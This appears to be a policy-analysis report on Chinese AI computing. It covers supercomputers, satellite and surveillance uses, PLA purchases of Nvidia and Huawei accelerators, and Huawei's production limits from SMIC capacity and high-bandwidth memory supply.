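A 64-bit multiplier takes up far more silicon than a 16-bit one, so chip designers have to choose how to divide the space between them. LineShine's LX2 processor performs 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second, close to the 67 trillion that Nvidia's H100 performs. With 16-bit numbers, the LX2 reaches 241 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. Both chips draw about 700 watts.

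The same difference appears in tests of whole machines. The HPL-MxP test solves equations like Linpack's, but does most of the calculation at low precision and then refines the answer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine came fourth on this test with 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its Linpack speed. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine beat on Linpack, reached 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its Linpack speed.

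Slow memory is the larger handicap for the older Chinese machines. OceanLight's processor can read 307 gigabytes a second and Tianhe-3's MT-3000 only about 120, compared with 3,350 for an H100. In *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026), Lu, Luan and colleagues calculated that the MT-3000 must perform 135 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Their initial matrix multiplication method allowed only about 15, which limited the chip to 11% of its peak speed.

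They raised this to as much as 70% by rearranging how data moved through the chip and writing code by hand, then ran language models of up to 70 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the Tianhe hardware produced 67% to 84% more output than an Nvidia A800 setup. The comparison matched the two setups by theoretical speed, not number of chips, and the Nvidia setup used DeepSpeed, one of several available inference programs. The work shows that specialists can get good inference performance from such a machine with a lot of effort.

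Training a large language model on these supercomputers is possible but awkward. Alibaba, Tsinghua University and others ran BaGuaLu, a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, on 96,000 OceanLight processors. This shows that the machine had enough memory for a model of that size, but not that anyone trained the model long enough to make it useful.

LineShine is a stronger candidate. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reports that it reached 1.54 exaflops in AI training, about 15% of its 16-bit peak. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of data. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. LineShine would need about 25 days to do the same training if it ran a language model as efficiently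 as the reported workload. It could therefore plausibly train a large model, though one less capable than today's frontier models.

Scientists have so far used LineShine for smaller models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes using it to train models that predict the forces between atoms. LineShine still uses scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its processors hold about 1.5 petabytes of it, enough for some 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators.

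### Computing on satellites

A satellite that photographs the Earth can collect far more data than it can send to the ground. One remote-sensing satellite can produce about 0.1 petabytes, or 100,000 gigabytes, a day, according to the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). If it had an hour of contact with ground stations each day and a radio link of 1 gigabit a second, it could send 450 gigabytes, less than half a percent of what it collected.

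An AI chip on board a satellite can select which data to send. *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, from the United Nations programme UN-SPIDER, describes software that detects floods, fires or ships, discards poor images, ranks the findings by urgency and transmits the most important ones. A ship's position and a small picture of it might take 10 kilobytes, while the original image takes gigabytes. The same method would help a military find ships quickly.

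China's best-known project of this kind is the Three-Body Computing Constellation. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, and its partners launched the first 12 satellites in May 2025. Wang Jian, the lab's director, said that satellites currently discard nearly 90% of their data because they cannot process enough on board (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026). Wang has an interest in promoting the project, but the arithmetic above is consistent with his claim.

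After nine months of tests, the satellites were running 10 AI models for uses including natural resource surveys and "smart city" development, according to the Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). One model has 8 billion parameters, which take up only 8 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so they fit in ordinary memory and the satellite does not need HBM.

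Each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations a second, according to Xataka On's *China Takes Another Step Toward Conquering the Tech and Space Sectors*. Twelve at that speed would total 8.9 quadrillion, but Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* gives 5 quadrillion for the group, probably because only some of the satellites carry the fastest computer. If the figures refer to 8-bit arithmetic, the group has the computing power of two or three H100s, and the planned 2,800 satellites, with a target of 1,000 quadrillion operations a second, would match about 500. Even the full network could not train a large model, especially over laser links between moving satellites.

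These accounts give the computer's speed but don't identify its chip. Running 744 trillion operations a second would take about 600 watts at the efficiency of Google's 28 nm accelerator from 2015, or about 370 watts at that of Huawei's Ascend 310. A 28 nm computer is possible, but it would need large solar panels and radiators, so a finer node is more likely. The chip could also be foreign-made.

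### Surveillance cameras and police data centres

In face recognition, the camera finds a face in the picture and sends a cropped image to a data centre. A server there turns the image into a list of numbers, typically 512, that describes the face, then compares it with the lists for known people.

A 28 nm chip drawing a few watts can detect faces, which is about as hard as the simplest target recognition in a drone. Power efficiency matters less in a street camera than in a drone because the camera has a power cable.

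The server's workload depends on the number of faces. Suppose a city's cameras send 100,000 faces a second, and describing each one takes 25 billion operations. Checking each face against a police watchlist of a million people would add only about a billion more. The total is 2.6 quadrillion operations a second, which about 540 Ascend 310s or nine Ascend 950PRs could handle at 30% utilisation. A city could therefore use many small older chips without HBM, though it would need more servers and electricity.

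There is little public evidence on which chips police use. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, states that advanced AI chips power China's surveillance of minorities and dissidents. Its closest example is a facial recognition server that Minzu University, an institution for ethnic minorities, bought for a "smart classroom". The entry does not identify the server's chip, and the buyer was not the police.

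Routine face matching does not require advanced chips, but newer methods might. An officer could use a large model to search thousands of hours of video for "a man in a red coat who leaves a bag behind". Such a search takes far more arithmetic per frame than face matching and is much better suited to accelerators with HBM.

### AI boxes and vehicles

An "AI box" is a ready-made machine that combines chips, a trained model and software for a particular industry. A factory might use one to spot faulty parts, and an office might use one to answer questions about documents it does not want to send elsewhere. Pan reported in *Tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, that Huawei's Ascend 910B has become a popular chip for these boxes.

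Huawei's 910B is a 7 nm class accelerator with high-bandwidth memory. The later 910C combines two such processors, so a 910B has about half its speed and memory. That is roughly 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 64 gigabytes of memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. A model with 32 billion parameters would fill that memory at 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, halves the model to 32 gigabytes and leaves room for users' text. The chip can then read the whole model in 20 milliseconds, so it can produce up to 50 tokens a second for one user.

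A box with eight 910Bs would need about 35 years at full speed to do the calculations used to train DeepSeek-V3. It could still adapt a small model to a company's data, and thousands of 910Bs in one data centre could train a large model. Boxes for simple visual inspection do not need 910Bs, because analysing images from a camera over a production line is much the same task as analysing images from a camera on a drone.

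Cars also run small models on embedded chips, and Huawei sells driving computers that use smaller Ascend chips. Processing the sharper images from the drone example for eight cameras would take about 29 trillion operations a second, which requires a chip rated at roughly 100 trillion. A 28 nm design would draw about 80 watts for this, and one from the Ascend 310's generation about 50. An electric car uses thousands of watts to move, so it could easily power either. Basic driver assistance can therefore run on a mature-node chip without HBM, while a system that drives itself through city traffic uses larger models and benefits more from a finer node.

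| Use | Chip node | Needs HBM? | Could it train a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway supercomputers | Mature (28 nm), then domestic advanced (14 nm) | No | OceanLight perhaps, but inefficiently |
| Tianhe-3 | Probably domestic advanced | No | Perhaps, but inefficiently |
| LineShine | Probably domestic advanced (7 nm class) | Uses it | Plausibly, at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Three-Body satellites | Undisclosed | No | No |
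| Surveillance cameras | Mature is enough | No | No |
| Police data centres | Undisclosed; older chips can match faces | Only for larger models | Only with many large accelerators |
| AI boxes with the Ascend 910B | 7 nm class | Yes, for language models | Not one box; thousands of its chips could |
| Vehicles | Mature is enough for basic assistance | No | No |

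## What does the Chinese military run in data centres, and on whose chips?

The PLA wants data-centre AI mainly to process information. Its units have asked for systems that translate documents, search satellite images, advise commanders, coordinate drones, attack computer networks and produce propaganda. Much of this work needs only a few accelerators, and Chinese ones can do it. Yet military buyers have kept asking for Nvidia chips, including models the United States bars from China. They also appear to be turning more to Huawei.

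Most of the evidence comes from tenders, in which a military unit publishes a notice of what it wants, companies bid, and the unit may later announce the winner and the price. A notice is evidence of demand and an award is evidence that a supplier agreed to deliver, but neither proves that the chips arrived. Classified purchases do not appear in the public records.

### What military units ask for

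The broadest survey of these tenders comes from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that reviewed the PLA's 2020 chip contracts. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger collection using keywords and an OpenAI language model, then read many of them by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, data collection and hardware that might run AI, so not all of the requests are for AI systems. They did not count requests by task, because many notices were vague or covered several tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check the examples, because the notices have gone offline and the study omits references to them.

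Many of the requests concerned intelligence. Units wanted software to translate Ukrainian and English documents, translate streaming audio and video, recognise the voices of foreign leaders, and write weekly and monthly reports. Others wanted to find and track targets in satellite photographs, radar images and drone video. Maritime requests were especially common, and several were for software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings.

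Other requests were for decision-support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. One unit wanted to predict political events from news and other public sources. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think such systems appeal to the PLA partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement.

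One unit asked for a propaganda system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to make deepfakes, including face-swapped videos. Cyber requests included tools to trace intruders to their source and to test encryption methods. One of those methods was probably a standard that Japan's government used until 2013, which suggests an interest in reading old intercepted messages.

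Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. The study found no requests for major weapons systems. It interprets this pattern as widespread experimentation but does not establish which projects produced working systems.

### How much computing the tasks need

These jobs need very different amounts of arithmetic, and searching images needs little. Suppose a ship detector needs 30 billion operations to examine a tile of 640 by 640 pixels. If each pixel covers half a metre, the tile covers about 0.1 square kilometres. The South China Sea, at 3.5 million square kilometres, would take 34 million tiles and about 10¹⁸ operations. A single Huawei Ascend 910B running at 30% of its peak speed could do that in two and a half hours, so the PLA would have far more trouble collecting the images than searching them.

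Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, accepts that image recognition often does not require advanced chips, but argues that combining many sensor feeds, supporting decisions and running large language models do. That is true if "advanced" means data-centre accelerators in general, but it does not show that the accelerators must be American, because running a language model takes less hardware than training one.

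### The language models

PLA units want the same language models that Chinese companies and consumers use. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. A military unit can therefore run a model on a closed network without the developer receiving its data or knowing that it uses the model.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, gives examples of Chinese military requests involving DeepSeek. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key facts, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to work with systems for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March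 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found a similar notice, dated 10 July, in a joint investigation published in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), that notice also specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and used the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The two notices may therefore concern the same project. Neither is evidence that the PLA has used DeepSeek in a real cyberattack.

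The committees also found an October 2024 request to run models from Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

A Reuters review of 2025 PLA tenders found a dozen indicating the use of DeepSeek and one mentioning Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of tenders calling for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. The PLA's website carries about 25,000 notices a day, according to the foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, so these tenders are a tiny share of what the military buys.

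Some claims about what DeepSeek does for the military are doubtful. Researchers at Xian Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, which leaves little time for a language model to reason about each one, so a conventional simulator probably did most of the assessment. Reuters could not verify the claim.

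Military researchers have also reported problems. The Jamestown Foundation cites evaluations that found uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy warned that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also wrongly considered V3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, compact enough for small unmanned vehicles. Both models have 671 billion parameters, and neither would fit on a small drone.

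Some military researchers train their own models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that the researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, called distillation, takes much less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch.

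### What it takes to run one

A model's size determines the minimum number of chips needed to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Two Nvidia H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, just enough to hold it. Three Ascend 910Bs could also hold it, but software usually splits a model evenly across two, four or eight chips, so four is more practical.

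The chips read the whole 140-gigabyte model for each token, so their combined memory bandwidth divided by 140 gigabytes gives the maximum speed for one user, in tokens per second.

| Chip | Number used | Total memory (GB) | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) | 2 | 160 | 4.1 | 29 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | 160 | 6.7 | 48 |
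| Ascend 910B | 4 | 256 | 6.4 | 46 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 256 | 6.4 | 46 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 256 | 3.2 | 23 |

Real systems are slower because the chips have to exchange results and the software adds some delay, but even the lowest speed in the table is several times most people's reading speed. In theory, two 910Cs do this job better than two A100s, the Nvidia chip that appears most often in PLA records.

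The memory left over determines how many people can use the model at once. A typical model of this size needs about a third of a megabyte for each token of text it is working on, so a 10,000-token document takes 3.3 gigabytes. Four 910Bs have 116 gigabytes left, enough for about 35 such documents, while two H100s have 20 gigabytes left, enough for six.

A single server with four Chinese accelerators could handle a great deal of intelligence work, such as translation. Suppose four 910Bs translate 32 short documents at once, each with about 2,000 tokens of text in memory. Each step requires reading about 161 gigabytes and produces one token per document. The chips could take at most about 40 steps a second, producing a total of about 1,270 tokens. At half that speed, they would produce 55 million tokens a day, or roughly 50,000 pages.

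The full DeepSeek models need more memory, because their 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight 910Cs or sixteen 910Bs can hold them, since either set has 1,024 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek's design uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, so the models need only a modest amount of arithmetic.

McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s for "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. This is one of the few requests for which both the chips and the models are public. The laboratory probably wanted to model how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. DeepSeek-70B is presumably DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta.

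At 16 bits, the two models together fill 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. Sixteen is far more than a small team would need just to ask the models questions. Retraining a model takes more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter (2 for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction, and 12 for more precise copies and running averages). The larger model has 70 billion parameters, so retraining it would take about 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The order is therefore about the right size for adapting that model to the laboratory's own data, though the laboratory may also have wanted the chips for other simulations.

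Ten Ascend 910Cs would have the same amount of memory. The tender doesn't make clear why the laboratory preferred Nvidia, but the reason may be software, since much scientific code runs only on Nvidia chips unless someone rewrites it.

### Purchases of American chips

The PLA was already buying American AI chips before Washington restricted them, as CSET's review of 97 chips in 2020 contracts showed. According to fifotech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, CSET started with 66,321 tenders and narrowed them to 21,088 for equipment. It then searched those for keywords such as "processor", which left 323 tenders, of which only 24 explicitly mentioned AI chips.

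According to Wccftech, eleven contracts named a specific product, and all of those products came from Intel, Nvidia or AMD. It also reports that the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, any of which could have included AI products. The public sample is so small that the classified contracts could completely change this result.

These purchases were probably legal. CSET's *Silicon Twist* concluded that probably none of the 97 chips required an export licence at the time. The PLA bought the chips through Chinese intermediaries, and none of the seven that CSET identified was on a US list of restricted buyers.

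The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in autumn 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, which it could sell there until the United States restricted them too in October 2023. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a study by the business-intelligence company WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

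Some of the A100 records in those counts may date from before the 2022 ban, and WireScreen says the 70 A800 records date from the year or so when that chip was legal to sell to China. The counts are also of records rather than chips, and a record may cover one card or hundreds. The evidence that demand continued after the controls took effect is stronger than any estimate of how many restricted chips the PLA obtained.

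It is also unclear whether the chips were delivered. WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" them, but *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, from its sister publication The Wire China, says the records do not indicate whether restricted items reached the military. WireScreen itself reports failed tenders and suppliers that ran short. Nvidia disputes that the PLA relies on its chips at all.

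The largest contract in the study was for a cluster of 474 servers. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA institution that builds the Tianhe supercomputers, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan, about $55 million. If every server held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the cluster would have 3,792.

The price suggests that the cluster had fewer accelerators than this upper limit. It works out at about $116,000 a server, while Nvidia charged $199,000 for its own eight-chip A100 server at launch in 2020, so many of the servers probably held fewer than eight accelerators or none. Even at the upper limit, the cluster would have far fewer than the tens of thousands of accelerators that companies use to train frontier models.

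Some of the smaller purchases show more clearly what the chips are for. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a program that recovers passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Each guess is independent, so the work can easily be split among many chips without fast links between them. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, together with security equipment from American companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising cyberattacks.

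China's military was still seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons after the period that WireScreen studied, according to the November 2026 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission also said that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trailed the best American products. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported both findings.

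### The move to Chinese chips

Huawei chips have entered military computing since 2020, when CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and told Reuters that the military had increased its use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters saw demand for Huawei chips from PLA affiliates in its own review but could not confirm the increase. Cheung's finding also relies on contractors' own claims, which they have good reason to make because Beijing is pressing companies to use Chinese technology.

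Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company, builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the company has won AI hardware contracts worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and other defence buyers, and takes this as a sign that defence demand for domestic AI hardware is already substantial. Another company, Landship Information Technology, said in a promotional paper that its Huawei-based system could quickly identify targets in satellite images.

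Patent applications mention both American and Chinese chips. Over two years, academics at NUDT and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research, filed 35 applications that mentioned the A100. They filed 15 AI-related ones that cited Ascend hardware. In June 2025 the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering applied to patent a system, trained on A100s, that detects targets in satellite or aerial images.

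Patent counts probably exaggerate Nvidia's role in current purchases. In patents, laboratories describe equipment they already own, and Reuters could not tell whether the chips had entered China before the ban. Patents also reflect what researchers use, which may differ from what operational units buy.

The Chinese military seems to use both Chinese and American chips, but the proportions are not clear from its tenders. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the PLA procurement documents they reviewed require domestic technology. They also found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, for example, a buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

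### American chips inside Chinese servers

A Chinese-brand server may still contain American accelerators. Accelerators are separate from a server's case, main board, ordinary processors and memory, so a Chinese company can build all of those and add Nvidia chips. According to WireScreen, military units often sought Nvidia accelerators in servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves. Such a deal looks like the purchase of a Chinese server.

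This makes claims about domestic hardware harder to interpret. A contractor that names the Ascend chip, as 100 Trust does, makes a more specific claim than one that names only a Chinese server brand. The practice also means a search for "Nvidia" in procurement records will miss some purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that in some cases researchers had to identify the chips from their specifications because the buyers had not named them.

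Buyers can also place a few chips inside a much larger order. In late 2022 a Cyberspace Force unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56-million-yuan construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations. C4ADS found the same pattern among universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for about 12 million yuan between July 2025 and January 2026. These buyers were outside the PLA, though C4ADS says some had links to defence companies.

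The suppliers are too varied for a short blacklist to cover. WireScreen identified 374, from large listed companies to firms with a single employee. One had switched from trading food to distributing accelerators. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it analysed in the wider military AI market reported no state ownership.

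Some suppliers have belonged to Nvidia's partner programme. Sitonholy, for example, was an Nvidia "elite partner" in 2022, when it won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024, and Nvidia says it has not done business with the company for several years. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* found that other partners had won contracts from defence universities, subsidiaries of defence contractors and one PLA unit, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

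### Renting instead of buying

A military unit can also use American chips without owning any. It sends its program and data to a commercial data centre, which runs the job and returns the results. Customs officers can't intercept anything because no chips are shipped to the unit.

In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer. A core-hour is one processor core used for one hour, so a machine with 100,000 cores could supply that in just over four days. The unit also required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 accelerators. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force later appeared in WireScreen's records with a 20-million-yuan agreement to rent accelerator time from Paratera, a listed Chinese computing company.

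Purchases and rentals by Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, show why renting is attractive. The university researches military aircraft and missiles, though it is not part of the PLA. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200s, similar to the H100 but with more memory, for 874,700 yuan. In January its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each, for seven months, to adapt and train AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

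At those prices, buying an H200 costs as much as renting one for more than four and a half years. The university also rented older Nvidia chips, including at least 24 A100s for simulations of structures and fluid flow.

The university paid about 11 yuan per H200 per hour. At that rate, the Paratera agreement's 20 million yuan would pay for about 210 H200s running continuously for a year. The real number depends on which chips Paratera supplied and how much of the agreement the military used. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so civilian customers can use them when the military does not.

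## How many AI chips can China make, and what limits the number?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and that together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes. Huawei publishes no production figures, so all such figures are estimates. The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories have barely begun to make. As the memory supply grows, SMIC's advanced production lines, which make the logic dies, could become the tighter limit.

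### SMIC's production lines

Production of an Ascend 950 starts at SMIC, China's only foundry (contract chip factory) at the 7 nm class, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That percentage covers all its lines, including mature-node lines, so it is weak evidence of how full the advanced lines are.

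*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the ability to design chips. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines to expand, and each wafer occupies its existing machines for longer because it has to be patterned repeatedly. SMIC does not publish how many 7 nm-class wafers it makes.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

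Some of the dies on every wafer fail because of specks of dust or flaws in the pattern. If these defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. SMIC's defect density is not public, so take 0.2 as an illustration. For the Ascend 910C's logic dies, at 665 square millimetres (6.65 square centimetres), A × D is 1.33 and 26% of the dies work. For the Ascend 950's, at 400 square millimetres, A × D is 0.8 and the yield is 45%.

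More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. The table gives rough numbers for a standard 300-millimetre wafer with the same 0.2 defects per square centimetre.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies | 21 | 64 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 11 | 32 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 8 | 16 |

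On these assumptions, the smaller die triples the number of chips from each wafer and doubles their combined computing power, even though each chip is weaker. This explains why Huawei would replace the 910C with a slower chip just as it came to rely on SMIC.

The true yields could be lower or higher. In an Epoch AI example, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor yields 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 35% of the 950's dies would work. But the formula counts every flawed die as scrap, while chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of an accelerator die and sell the rest.

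Huawei needs much more of SMIC's capacity when the defect density is higher. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If a fifth of them fail during packaging, Huawei needs about 42,000 wafers at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, but 138,000 at 0.5. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors on the same lines. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 20 million processors the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 59,000 wafers at the lower defect density. Phones may therefore use more of SMIC's advanced capacity than accelerators.

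### The shortage of memory

HBM is hard to make because it is a stack of eight or twelve ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. The factory grinds each die thin and runs vertical wires through it, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeded 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 69% of twelve-layer ones.

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, as The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said that 20% to 30% of CXMT's output is usable, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. If they are right, SK Hynix gets roughly three times as much usable memory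 from the same number of wafers. One of them also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and that CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December.

Prices show how scarce the memory is. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM3E in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). At that price, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost about $16,000.

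Huawei raised the 950DT's price to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, in September. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports a rise of 20% to 50% in two months, while The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports 60%. The older 910C had already sold out in China by late August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

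Huawei has avoided part of the HBM shortage by using a different kind of memory in the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. This substitution is why the 950PR has low memory bandwidth.

Huawei says it designs the 950DT's memory itself but has given few details of who makes it. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as late as 25 November.

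### Packaging

The last step is packaging, for which Epoch AI assumes an 80% success rate. A failure at this step can waste two good logic dies and four good stacks of HBM.

Packaging is probably not the main limit today, because China has experienced packaging companies that can still import many of the tools they need. But packaging will get harder as Huawei carries out its plan to double performance with each new Ascend generation. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 will probably move to N+4, which adds only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A chip with twice as much silicon also uses twice as much of SMIC's wafer output.

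### What the 1.5 million chips contain

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory supply. For each source of memory, it works out how much Huawei can get and which Ascend chip the memory fits, then divides that supply by the amount in each chip to get the number of chips. The H100-equivalents in the table are based on the chips' theoretical speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
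|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile of foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its chips would provide only 6% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

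The evidence differs from row to row. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggled memory by converting excess revenue at two distributors into gigabytes at an assumed price, a method it calls "highly speculative". The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, which gives it some support, though half of Epoch AI's count already comes from reports of Huawei's plans.

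Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese HBM production on SemiAnalysis figures, in which CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the increase. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output, and adds 10% more memory from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

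Even so, 240,000 chips looks high if no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November. Leaving out Chinese HBM entirely would not change the comparison much, since Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

### Why other forecasts differ

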